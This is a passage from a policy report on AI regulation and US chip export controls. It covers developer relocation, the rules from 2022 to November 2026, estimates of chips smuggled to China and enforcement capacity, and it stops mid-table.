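OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 was closer to a test of approval, although it didn't concern model safety. The company wanted to turn its commercial arm into a more conventional corporation, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could have sued to stop it. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving the state if the plan ran into trouble, but OpenAI denied planning to leave. In October Bonta decided not to oppose the restructuring and announced that OpenAI had promised to stay in California. An official who can refuse something a company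 badly wants can therefore require the company to stay in exchange for approval.

These episodes are weak evidence about how companies would respond to a strict licence. Companies threaten to leave while a law is still a draft, and legislators may then soften it. TIME reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the AI Act and that some of the changes it wanted appeared in a later draft. SB 53 is also much milder than SB 1047. A company that accepts a law it helped to weaken might still leave if regulators could block its best model.

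As Redwood Research argues, the US government could probably stop an American developer from leaving the country. It would have much less reason to interfere with a move from California to Texas. After such a move, the developer would still be subject to federal law and to any California rules that apply to everyone doing business in the state.

### What happened in banking and heavy industry

Banking is a useful comparison because it has a much longer record of responses to regulation than AI, and because money, like computing work, can cross a border without a factory having to move. *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows* (2012), by Joel Houston, Chen Lin and Yue Ma, compared lending from 26 countries to 120 others between 1996 and 2007. Banks sent more money to countries with lighter rules than their own, but this tendency was much stronger where the receiving country was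 rich and protected property and creditors well.

AI developers would probably be similarly choosy. A data centre full of advanced chips is worth billions of dollars, and a frontier model's parameters may be worth more, so a developer would hesitate to put either in a country where officials might seize them or thieves might copy the parameters. The permissive jurisdictions that matter most are therefore likely to be stable, well-connected countries, which also have the most to lose from a dispute with Washington or Brussels.

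*Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (2014), by Shekhar Aiyar, Charles Calomiris and Tomasz Wieladek, comes closer to measuring how much of a rule's effect relocation could undo. Between 1998 and 2007, British regulators set a separate capital requirement for each bank they supervised, but UK branches of foreign banks answered to regulators in their home countries. When the British requirements rose, the supervised banks lent less and the foreign branches lent more, offsetting about a third of the reduction.

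Competitors outside the rule were already in the market and took over some of the business, so no bank had to move. An approval regime could leak in the same way if a delayed American developer lost customers to a Chinese one, and counting the companies that left would miss this. The one-third figure does not transfer directly to AI, though, because loans from different banks are close substitutes, while a customer who wants the most capable model may have only two or three suppliers.

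Researchers have studied whether strict environmental rules push factories to countries with weaker ones, known as pollution havens. In *US Environmental Regulation and FDI* (2010), Rema Hanna followed American multinationals from 1966 to 1999. The Clean Air Act imposed stricter rules on some industries and counties than on others, so she could compare companies that faced more regulation with those that faced less. The stricter rules led the affected companies to increase their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%. The companies did not favour developing countries, where one might expect the weakest rules.

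Factories are expensive to move, which may explain why the effect is modest. Josh Ederington, Arik Levinson and Jenny Minier used data on American imports in *Footloose and Pollution-Free* (2005) and found that the industries with the highest pollution costs also tended to be the hardest to relocate. Environmental costs had a larger effect on trade in industries that could move easily, so averages across all manufacturing understate how strongly those industries react.

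AI training is much easier to move than steelmaking. A developer can rent chips abroad, send its data over a network and bring back the finished model the same way. Being refused a licence is also a bigger burden than having to install a pollution filter. Both differences suggest that strict licensing of training would cause more movement than Hanna found, at least if the rule applied only to training inside the country and chips were available elsewhere.

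### Power, land and subsidies

A country with lax rules cannot host much training without suitable data centres. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) estimates how much data-centre capacity each region will have at the end of 2026. The figures include sites that do ordinary computing as well as AI.

| Region | Capacity (gigawatts) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
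| United States | 56 | 50% |
| China | 24 | 22% |
| Rest of Asia-Pacific | 15 | 14% |
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 14 | 13% |
| Latin America | 2 | 2% |

An American developer that wanted to avoid both American and Chinese jurisdiction would have to find room in the remaining 31 gigawatts, much of which other customers already use. The largest new AI campuses need about a gigawatt each, and a developer would struggle to find that much spare capacity in one place at short notice. Smaller runs are easier to place, since the 36,000 chips in ByteDance's Malaysian plan, for example, would need well under a tenth of a gigawatt.

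Electricity, land and subsidies also make it hard to tell why a data centre is where it is. Wen (2026), in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test*, says that land, power and fast-growing digital markets have drawn both American and Chinese technology companies to Southeast Asia. The American companies could use the same chips at home, so at least part of the region's boom is not due to companies avoiding chip controls.

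China subsidises electricity for data centres and has cut bills by up to half for some of the largest, according to Chatham House's *Low-cost Chinese AI models forge ahead, even in the US* (2025). Alibaba and ByteDance still trained models abroad, presumably because better chips mattered more to them than cheaper electricity.

New capacity can also appear quickly once customers want it. In the Malaysian state of Johor, data-centre capacity under contract grew from less than 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2.3 gigawatts by August 2026, Wallstreetcn reports. Some of that capacity has not been built, since customers can sign contracts well before a site is working. Even so, a shortage of power and buildings looks more likely to delay a large move by a few years than to prevent it, as long as the host country can still import the chips.

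## What the chip export rules cover, from 2022 to November 2026

American law mostly determines whether a country can import the chips for a large training run, even if a factory in Taiwan makes them. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted exports of AI chips based on their performance in October 2022. It has changed the rules several times since, usually to close a loophole that buyers had found or an earlier change had created.

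### How the law works

The Export Administration Regulations include a list of controlled goods, software and technology. An AI chip is on the list if it is powerful enough. The main measure of power is total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations per second times the bit length of the numbers used. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. It can perform twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers, but each counts half as much, so the TPP is the same.

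Whether the sale of a listed chip needs a licence depends on the destination, the buyer and the intended use. BIS sorts countries into groups, and the most important one for AI is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia and Iran. The chip rules treat Macau the same way. BIS also decides in advance how it will review each kind of application. Under a presumption of denial, the applicant should expect a refusal, while case-by-case review leaves the outcome open.

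The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to goods made abroad with certain American technology or software, or in a plant whose main equipment comes from such technology. The rule can cover a Taiwanese chip because practically every advanced chip factory uses American machines. In 2023, for example, BIS put two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries on its Entity List, a register of companies that need a licence for items other buyers can get freely. Any foundry that made chips for them then needed BIS's permission to deliver, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains.

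Parallel controls limit China's ability to make its own chips. In December 2024, BIS extended them to more chipmaking machines and, for the first time, to high-bandwidth memory, through *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The rule added eight entries to the control list and revised eight others, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). It also extended American control over foreign-made items, which mattered most for memory because two of the three suppliers are South Korean. BIS exempted machines shipped from the Netherlands and Japan, which have their own controls, accepting the differences between national rules that American toolmakers complain about.

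### From October 2022 to the Diffusion Rule

Before October 2022, most Chinese companies could buy the best AI chips. The first rule required a licence to send China any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800 that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded with the H800, an H100 with slower links, which was legal to sell in China and almost as useful for training.

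BIS closed this gap a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which dropped the link-speed test and added a limit on performance relative to chip size. Nvidia then designed the weaker H20 to stay just below the new limits.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Licence for China under the 2022 rule? | Under the 2023 revision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | Yes | Yes |
| H100 | 15,800 | Yes | Yes |
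| H800 | 15,800 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,400 | No | No, until a separate order in April 2025 |

The 2023 revision also required licences for exports to more than 40 further countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, because chips might pass through them to China. And it covered any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in an arms-embargoed country, wherever the company took delivery, so a Chinese company could no longer buy an H100 through its subsidiary in Singapore. But companies from other countries could still fill data centres in Malaysia or Indonesia with H100s and rent them to Chinese customers.

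A Chinese company could also design its own chip and order it from a foreign foundry. In January 2025 BIS responded with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The rule required foundries and chip packagers to presume that an advanced processor was a restricted data-centre chip unless they could show otherwise.

The same month, BIS published the Diffusion Rule, as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), in an attempt to deal with third countries all at once. The rule required licences worldwide but exempted small orders and favoured countries, and it capped most other countries at 790 million TPP each through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Companies that met security standards could have applied to build data centres outside this allowance. A country in this middle tier could have hosted a frontier training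 run under these limits, but probably not a whole industry of them.

The rule would also have required a licence to export the parameters of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* notes that the control extended to some parameters produced abroad on chips made with American technology. A developer that had trained a model on Nvidia chips in a permissive jurisdiction could therefore have needed American permission to move it to another country. Open-weight models were exempt, and so were many transfers by companies based in the United States and its close allies.

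When the Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule but left the text in the regulations for another 18 months. Malaysia, Indonesia and other countries outside the 2023 list could still import advanced chips without a licence, so the gap for rented chips remained.

### The H200 rule and the guidance on subsidiaries

On 15 January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed the rules for China itself. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports of chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 but more memory, qualifies for case-by-case review, as does AMD's competing MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900.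 Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds the limit, with a TPP of about 36,000.

The conditions mainly protect American buyers. An exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American order or take up foundry capacity that American customers need. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau cannot exceed half of what the company has shipped for use in the United States. TSMC makes most of the chips in Taiwan, but exporters must ship them from the United States after an independent American laboratory has tested a sample.

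The conditions also require the buyer to screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote access, and the exporter to list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year.

The Bureau of Industry and Security kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites outside China, so for most of 2026 the law treated the same company in three ways. ByteDance could apply for H200s in Beijing with some hope of success. It could expect a refusal if it applied to own them in Malaysia. It needed no licence to rent them, or even much better chips, from a Malaysian company.

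Some exporters doubted that the ban on sales to foreign subsidiaries was still in force, because the Diffusion Rule had moved it into the worldwide licence requirement that BIS then decided not to enforce. In May 2026 BIS issued guidance saying that the ban had applied continuously since November 2023. Data centres that were otherwise following the rules did not have to stop using chips they already had, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*. The guidance made it clear again who could own the chips but did not cover renting them.

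Ownership rules remain looser for goods other than advanced AI chips. In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms, then suspended the change weeks later during a trade truce with China. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. The suspension affects advanced AI chips less, because the headquarters test already covers Chinese subsidiaries whether or not their parent is on the list.

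### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS finally restricted renting with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. Tang (2026) reports in *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology* that Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China.

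The legal obstacle was BIS's 2009 advice that remote use is not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, says that the new rule narrows this position without abandoning it. BIS still does not treat the rental itself as an export, but it requires a licence to send chips to a data centre that will rent them to customers the rule targets.

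An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre providing a "significant" amount of compute to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. Under export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so an exporter cannot avoid the requirement by not asking. The requirement applies wherever the foreign data centre is, including in allied countries such as Japan. The rule is not a ban, because BIS reviews applications case by case.

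The duty to get a licence can also arise after the sale. If a data centre bought its chips for local customers and later begins renting a significant amount of compute to a Chinese company, the owner or operator needs a licence for the change of use. This applies even to an owner who had no part in the original export. A foreign server maker also cannot rely on the usual exemption for products with only a small share of American content, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS also kept the worldwide reach that the Diffusion Rule had given the foreign direct product rule for chips. A chip that goes from Taiwan to Germany without needing a licence therefore remains under American jurisdiction, and a German operator could need a licence later.

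Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they will "face future export restrictions". That threat matters most to operators that plan to keep buying American chips. Morrison Foerster also thinks some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier remote-access deals are contestable. An operator that relied on the 2009 advice has reason to worry about the legality of its deals, since its contracts may have years left to run.

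The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses what a shopper or social-media user sees next. ByteDance can therefore rent chips abroad to choose videos for TikTok users, but would need a licence to train a language model on the same scale. The exemption makes compliance harder to check, because the same chips can do both jobs and counting them does not show which one they are doing.

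A separate provision requires a licence for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. The 2023 licence requirements for the Gulf states, Vietnam and others are also back in force. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent can still ship to their own sites in the five new countries without this licence, as long as the exporter reports the shipments. They still need a licence to rent significant compute there to Chinese customers. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list. BIS says it will consider penalties for governments that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system.

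BIS also tightened the rules for foundries and packagers when a chip's designer is in a country where buying a restricted chip requires a licence. An advanced processor is presumed to be a restricted chip, and in these cases that presumption is now harder to rebut. BIS formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule too, including the entry for model parameters, so the regulations no longer contain a general control written for models. If an American developer tried to move its parameters abroad, the government would have to rely on broader powers, such as the one Lutnick used in his June letter to Anthropic.

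The new licence applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so it does not appear to cover a chip that an American cloud company buys and uses in the United States, even if a Chinese developer rents it. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control that remote access.

### What the threshold allows

Compute becomes significant when the chips' combined TPP exceeds 12,000,000. That is about 760 H100s, at 15,800 TPP each, or about 330 B200s. The limit is close to the 1,000 chips above which Trager and colleagues would license a data centre.

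At 16 bits, 12,000,000 TPP is equal to 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. If a developer gets 40% of that in practice, training proceeds at 3 × 10^17 operations per second:

10^25 ÷ (3 × 10^17) ≈ 3.3 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 386 days

A developer at the limit would therefore need just over a year to train a model that reaches the EU's threshold, and more than ten years to train one that reaches California's, by which time the model would be out of date.

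These times depend on the precision of the numbers used in training. A developer that trains with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones can perform twice as many operations for the same TPP. If it used the chips equally well, it would reach the EU's threshold in a little over six months. In practice the gain is usually smaller, because some of the work still needs higher precision.

A threshold set by training compute also misses models that need less of it. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s. The same run would take about five months on 760 of those chips. V3 dates from December 2024 and is far behind the frontier now, but this shows that the limit allows more than small experiments. It also leaves plenty of room to fine-tune someone else's open-weight model.

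The rental deals described earlier are nowhere near the limit. The table assumes that all the chips are B200s.

| Renter and place | Chips | Total TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, Indonesia | 2,300 | 83 million | 7 |
| Tencent, Japan | 15,000 | 540 million | 45 |
| ByteDance, Malaysia (planned) | 36,000 | 1.3 billion | 108 |

An operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's chips among several connected buildings. Morrison Foerster says the total covers "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources and balance work between them as a single system. The test suits training, because a developer that spreads one run across several sites has to connect them. It works less well for serving a finished model, because separate sites can each answer users without exchanging much data.

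### No test of the model

None of these rules depends on whether a model has passed a safety test. The H200 rule requires an independent laboratory to test the chip's speed and memory. In October 2024 BIS began letting approved foreign data centres import chips under a general authorisation. The standards described in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded* cover physical security and cybersecurity. The Diffusion Rule's control on parameters depended on how much compute was used to train a model, who was sending it, and where it was going.

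Of these rules, the November rule comes closest to addressing dangerous models. BIS justifies it partly by the risk that foreign actors will use advanced AI to develop weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. But the licence requirement depends on where the customer is headquartered and the amount of compute. A Beijing company with an excellent safety record would need a licence to rent the same chips that a Paris company could rent without one, even if the Paris company had never tested a model.

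The rules therefore do little to stop the relocation that an American approval regime might cause. A developer that moved its headquarters from San Francisco to Paris after a refusal could still buy or rent advanced chips in France without a licence, unless the government used its reserve powers. If the standing export rules were the only limit, q in the earlier model, the share of the needed chips that a developer can get abroad, would be close to 1. An American company that kept its headquarters at home could also train in Malaysia, provided the exporter reported the chip shipment. If the approval regime covered only training on American soil, the United States could not review that training run, even though it had a record of the shipment.

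## How many restricted chips get through, and how the rules are enforced

Restricted chips reach China despite the rules. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He had insisted for years that there was no evidence of this. The argument now is about how many chips get through and who ends up with them.

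### Estimates of diverted chips

Diversion means moving controlled chips to a buyer or use that the rules do not allow. In 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had diverted about 140,000 chips to China during 2024. They multiplied the number of sellers in the Chinese market by the likely sales of each. Both figures were uncertain, so their range ran from 20,000 to 800,000 chips. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended the estimate to cover 2025.

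Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses two methods to estimate the total computing power smuggled into China. The first starts on the export side, with allegations in indictments and press investigations that add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents (the computing power of that many H100s). It reduces this figure for allegations that might be false and chips that might never have arrived, then scales it up for undetected smuggling. The second starts on the Chinese side and updates the CNAS method with newer reports about sellers and order sizes. The two methods gave 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, and the combined estimate was 660,000 by the end of 2025.

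The result depends heavily on what share of smuggling becomes known. Epoch AI's central assumption is 25%, but it treats anything from 10% to 80% as plausible. Nobody has measured the rate for chips, so Epoch drew partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Roughly nine-tenths of the export-side total comes from allegations about Megaspeed and about employees of the server maker Super Micro, and no court has ruled on either set of allegations.

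The largest published figure comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the chip supply chain. In November, its *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) reported that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. The figure is based on the firm's own model of where every AI chip is made and sent, and it excludes chips that Nvidia designed to comply with American rules, such as the H20.

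In December, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) backed this up with public trade statistics. By value, China reports importing 75 times as many servers from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending there. A gap like this can be innocent, because China records where goods were made while Taiwan records where it shipped them, and the category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. Prices are better evidence. The Malaysian and Indonesian trade figures imply an average of $350,000 to $450,000 per server, which is typical of an AI server and far too much for an ordinary one. The paper puts the value visible in these statistics at about $11 billion or more in 2026. Customs records do not show which chips are inside, so this is still an inference.

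The number of chips that 1.5 gigawatts can run depends on how much power each chip uses. Including its share of the server and cooling, an H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts and a B200 about 2, so 1.5 gigawatts would run roughly 1.1 million H100s or 750,000 B200s. A B200 does about 2.3 times as much work as an H100, so the total is between 1.1 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* gives a higher chip count because it assumes only one kilowatt per chip.

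| Estimate | Period | Method | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | Sellers multiplied by sales | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | Extension of the CNAS estimate | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | Known cases, combined with sellers and sales | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |
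| SemiAnalysis (Patel and colleagues) | To November 2026 | Supply-chain model | Over 1.5 gigawatts, or about 1.1–1.7 million H100-equivalents | None given |

The last two estimates are closer than they look. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved about 480,000 H100-equivalents in 2025 alone. At that pace, the total would have reached about 1.1 million by mid-November 2026, the bottom of the converted SemiAnalysis range.

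Counts based only on documents are far lower. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found 56 restricted chips in about six months of purchasing records from Chinese universities and research institutions. It also traced 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS says these figures almost certainly understate the true volume.

### Compared with legal supply

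Epoch AI's central estimate implies that smuggled chips made up about a third of all the compute in China at the end of 2025. Legal imports and domestic production supplied the rest, about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia's H20 accounted for about 220,000 of those before the US government restricted it.

Licensed sales have added little since then. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the January 2026 rule could allow exports of up to a million chips. BIS approved licences for 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to send, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). But EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the records are labelled "Approved, not shipped". Grunewald, who worked on the CNAS estimate,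 thinks only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November. That is less than a tenth of what Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought in during 2025.

The smuggled total is also large by American standards. Epoch AI compares its estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents to all the computing power that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had at the end of 2025. The chips in SemiAnalysis's estimate would fill one and a half of the largest new AI campuses. But an American developer can use a whole campus for one training run, while the smuggled chips are probably scattered among many owners.

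### Allegations and outcomes

Most of the large cases are still unproven.

| Case | Allegation | Scale | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro employees | Diverted AI servers to China | $2.5 billion of servers | US prosecutors have charged several people, including a co-founder |
| Megaspeed, Singapore | Some of its chips went to China | About 50,000 chips missing from an audit, though Nvidia says it later found nearly all | Under criminal investigation and on the Entity List; denies smuggling |
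| Aperia, Singapore | Its chief executive ran a smuggling operation | About 10,000 H100s, worth $250 million | He has pleaded not guilty |
| Hao Global, United States | Smuggled chips to China | 1,776 chips | Plea deal |

The Hao Global case is the smallest of the four and the only one that has led to an admission of guilt. It was part of Operation Gatekeeper, which the Justice Department announced on 8 December 2025. The same day, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China (The Wire China, 2026).

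The Super Micro indictment explicitly places only $510 million of servers in China, although other passages suggest that at least half of the $2.5 billion got there. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) notes that the Bangkok company reported to have received the servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity to run them, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred. This makes it hard to believe that the company bought them all for its own use, but does not show where they went.

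### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. It rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal at the time. In late 2025, Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request and found about 86,000 chips, but could not locate the other 50,000. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses, but did not say how many it had found there. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers, according to Grunewald.

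The US government has not publicly found that Megaspeed diverted anything. In late November BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" of diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the rule does not say any diversion occurred. Singapore's police found no offence, but they warned Alice Huang, the company's former head, and barred her from returning. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that investigations continue.

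Megaspeed had given earlier reasons for suspicion. It had no customers when it became an official Nvidia cloud partner in November 2023, and it ended that year with $5.7 million in cash, according to Chris McGuire in the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026). It then raised enough to buy billions of dollars' worth of chips.

Congress is examining whether the government acted too slowly against Megaspeed. The Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026) say in a joint statement that Commerce opened its investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, and inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean officers that June. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the same month. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation, and Commerce paused its own at Justice's request, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.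 Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). BIS did not blacklist Megaspeed until 17 months after the inspection, and in the meantime the company reportedly kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers.

Nvidia's top lawyer contacted Commerce officials about the Megaspeed case after Singapore detained Alice Huang. Senior House Democrats asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick whether Nvidia had contacted the investigators and whether anyone had halted the inquiry, and gave him until 1 December to answer, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Investigators often hand serious cases to prosecutors, so the handover by itself is weak evidence of interference.

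Hanson (2026), in *GOP senator threatens to subpoena Trump Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick*, reports that Republican Senator John Kennedy says there is "an appearance" that Commerce is not enforcing the controls, but has not presented specific evidence that it knowingly let chips through. The Senate Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena in case Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick does not appear on 17 December. McGuire thinks the most important task of the hearings was to establish how many chips went to China, and that Huang's evasive answers left this unresolved.

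### The capacity to enforce

BIS is small for the job. Its budget was $191 million in fiscal 2024, and Megaspeed alone eventually imported chips worth about 24 times that. The agency's 500 to 600 staff also oversaw exports of aircraft parts, chemicals, software and much else. In 2025 a single BIS officer reportedly covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. The agency therefore depends on sellers to check their own customers, and McGuire considers the Megaspeed affair a warning against doing so.

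A smuggler can face up to 20 years in prison, and BIS can impose a civil fine of twice the value of the transaction. The joint statement reports 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. It also reports an eighteen-fold rise in monetary penalties compared with the Biden years, but that figure covers all export-control cases, so it is weak evidence about chip enforcement.

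A rough calculation suggests that fines alone do not deter much smuggling. Smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times their original price, so a smuggler gains 50% to 100% before costs. If the authorities detected a quarter of shipments and always collected the maximum fine, the expected fine would be 50% of the original price, enough to cancel out only the lower end of the markup. But many smugglers live where American courts cannot reach them, so prison and the loss of future supply probably matter more.

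Paying insiders to report violations could cheaply increase the share that are detected. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a Senate bill introduced in 2025, proposed giving whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting fines. Such rewards would suit chip smuggling because the employees who install and move servers may notice a missing shipment long before an inspector does.

American investigators also need help from the countries that chips pass through. Singapore took part in the Megaspeed inspection and is prosecuting Aperia's chief executive on charges of defrauding the server suppliers. But it does not generally enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so a company could break American export law without committing an offence in Singapore. Malaysia went further in July 2025 by requiring permits to export or transship advanced American AI chips. This gives its officials a legal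 reason to stop a shipment, but the effect depends on how often they inspect.

### The first weeks of the November rule

The rule of 19 November 2026, which requires licences for large rentals to Chinese companies and for chip shipments to five more countries, disrupted business almost at once. Nvidia reportedly had its manufacturers stop sending AI servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Dell and Super Micro told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order, according to reports cited by Nanos and colleagues. Data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and banks had paused related loans.

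AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business as delayed or cancelled since the rule. Tencent's deal in Japan was worth $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. At that price, $12.58 billion would pay for access to about 157,000 B200s. This is a rough estimate, because contracts vary in length and some of the customers may not be Chinese. Delayed deals could also go ahead once BIS starts granting licences.

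The rule may not be the only cause, because it took effect during the Megaspeed scandal, when suppliers and banks already had reasons to be nervous. The next day, President Trump said that the United States would not allow data centres to go to other countries and threatened "tremendous penalties", but gave no details. Companies may have been reacting to his remarks as much as to the rule itself.

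Cutting off legal rental could also make smuggling more attractive. Epoch AI attributes part of the growth in smuggling during 2025 to the restriction on H20s, which left Chinese buyers with fewer legal options. Before the rule, Patel and colleagues warned that remote access to chips outside China let the United States monitor Chinese developers and cut them off almost instantly. The United States can't do either with a smuggled chip in a Chinese data centre. Existing operators have until February 2027 to get licences, so any shift towards smuggling will take time to appear.

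### Many small buyers or one large training run

The 660,000 chips could have gone to thousands of buyers with a few hundred each, or to several developers with enough to train a frontier model. Press investigations in 2024 mostly found small sales. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 sellers, many with only dozens of chips a month, and one seller told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. More recent allegations involve much larger quantities.

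The table shows how long a training run would take with diversions of different sizes, assuming that one developer gets all the chips and that each H100-equivalent delivers 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, again about 40% of its peak.

| Diversion | H100-equivalents | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University purchases found by C4ADS, if all H100s | 56 | 14 years | 140 years | 1,400 years |
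| Largest single order in Epoch AI's notes, for an appliance company | 2,400 | 4 months | 3.3 years | 33 years |
| Super Micro servers that the indictment places in China | About 29,000 | 10 days | 14 weeks | 2.7 years |
| Megaspeed chips missing from the first audit | About 111,000 | 3 days | 4 weeks | 9 months |

An order of a few hundred chips could not support a run above 10^26 FLOP on its own, so a regime that reviews only runs above that threshold could tolerate many such orders. The chips are still useful for research, fine-tuning open-weight models and serving customers. A single diversion on the scale alleged in the Super Micro case could support a run above 10^26 FLOP. If the threshold were 10^25 FLOP, even the appliance company's order would be enough for a run above it.

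Brokers can split a large shipment of diverted chips among many customers. The most direct evidence that a leading developer uses banned chips inside China comes from Chinese financing filings that describe Moonshot AI as renting restricted Nvidia servers there, though Moonshot disputes the filings.

Small leaks matter more for a developer that has been refused approval. In the illustrative model, stopping such a developer from moving abroad could require limiting it to a twentieth of the chips it needed. For a run planned on 100,000 H100s, the limit would be 5,000. The servers that the Super Micro indictment places in China would amount to almost six times that. Such a limit is particularly hard to enforce in China, however, because reselling restricted chips is legal there. A country that had agreed to an approval regime could outlaw the resale market and inspect its own data centres, which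 American officials cannot do in China.

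## Have the controls held back the developers they target?

China is the only large AI power that the United States has tried to cut off from advanced chips, so nearly all the evidence on whether such controls work comes from there. If the controls work as intended, China gets fewer and worse chips, its developers have less compute, and their models fall behind. The evidence is good on chips, fair on compute and weak on models.

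### The chips China can make

Epoch AI (2026) estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. Nvidia will make about four times as many, and its chips are much more powerful.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
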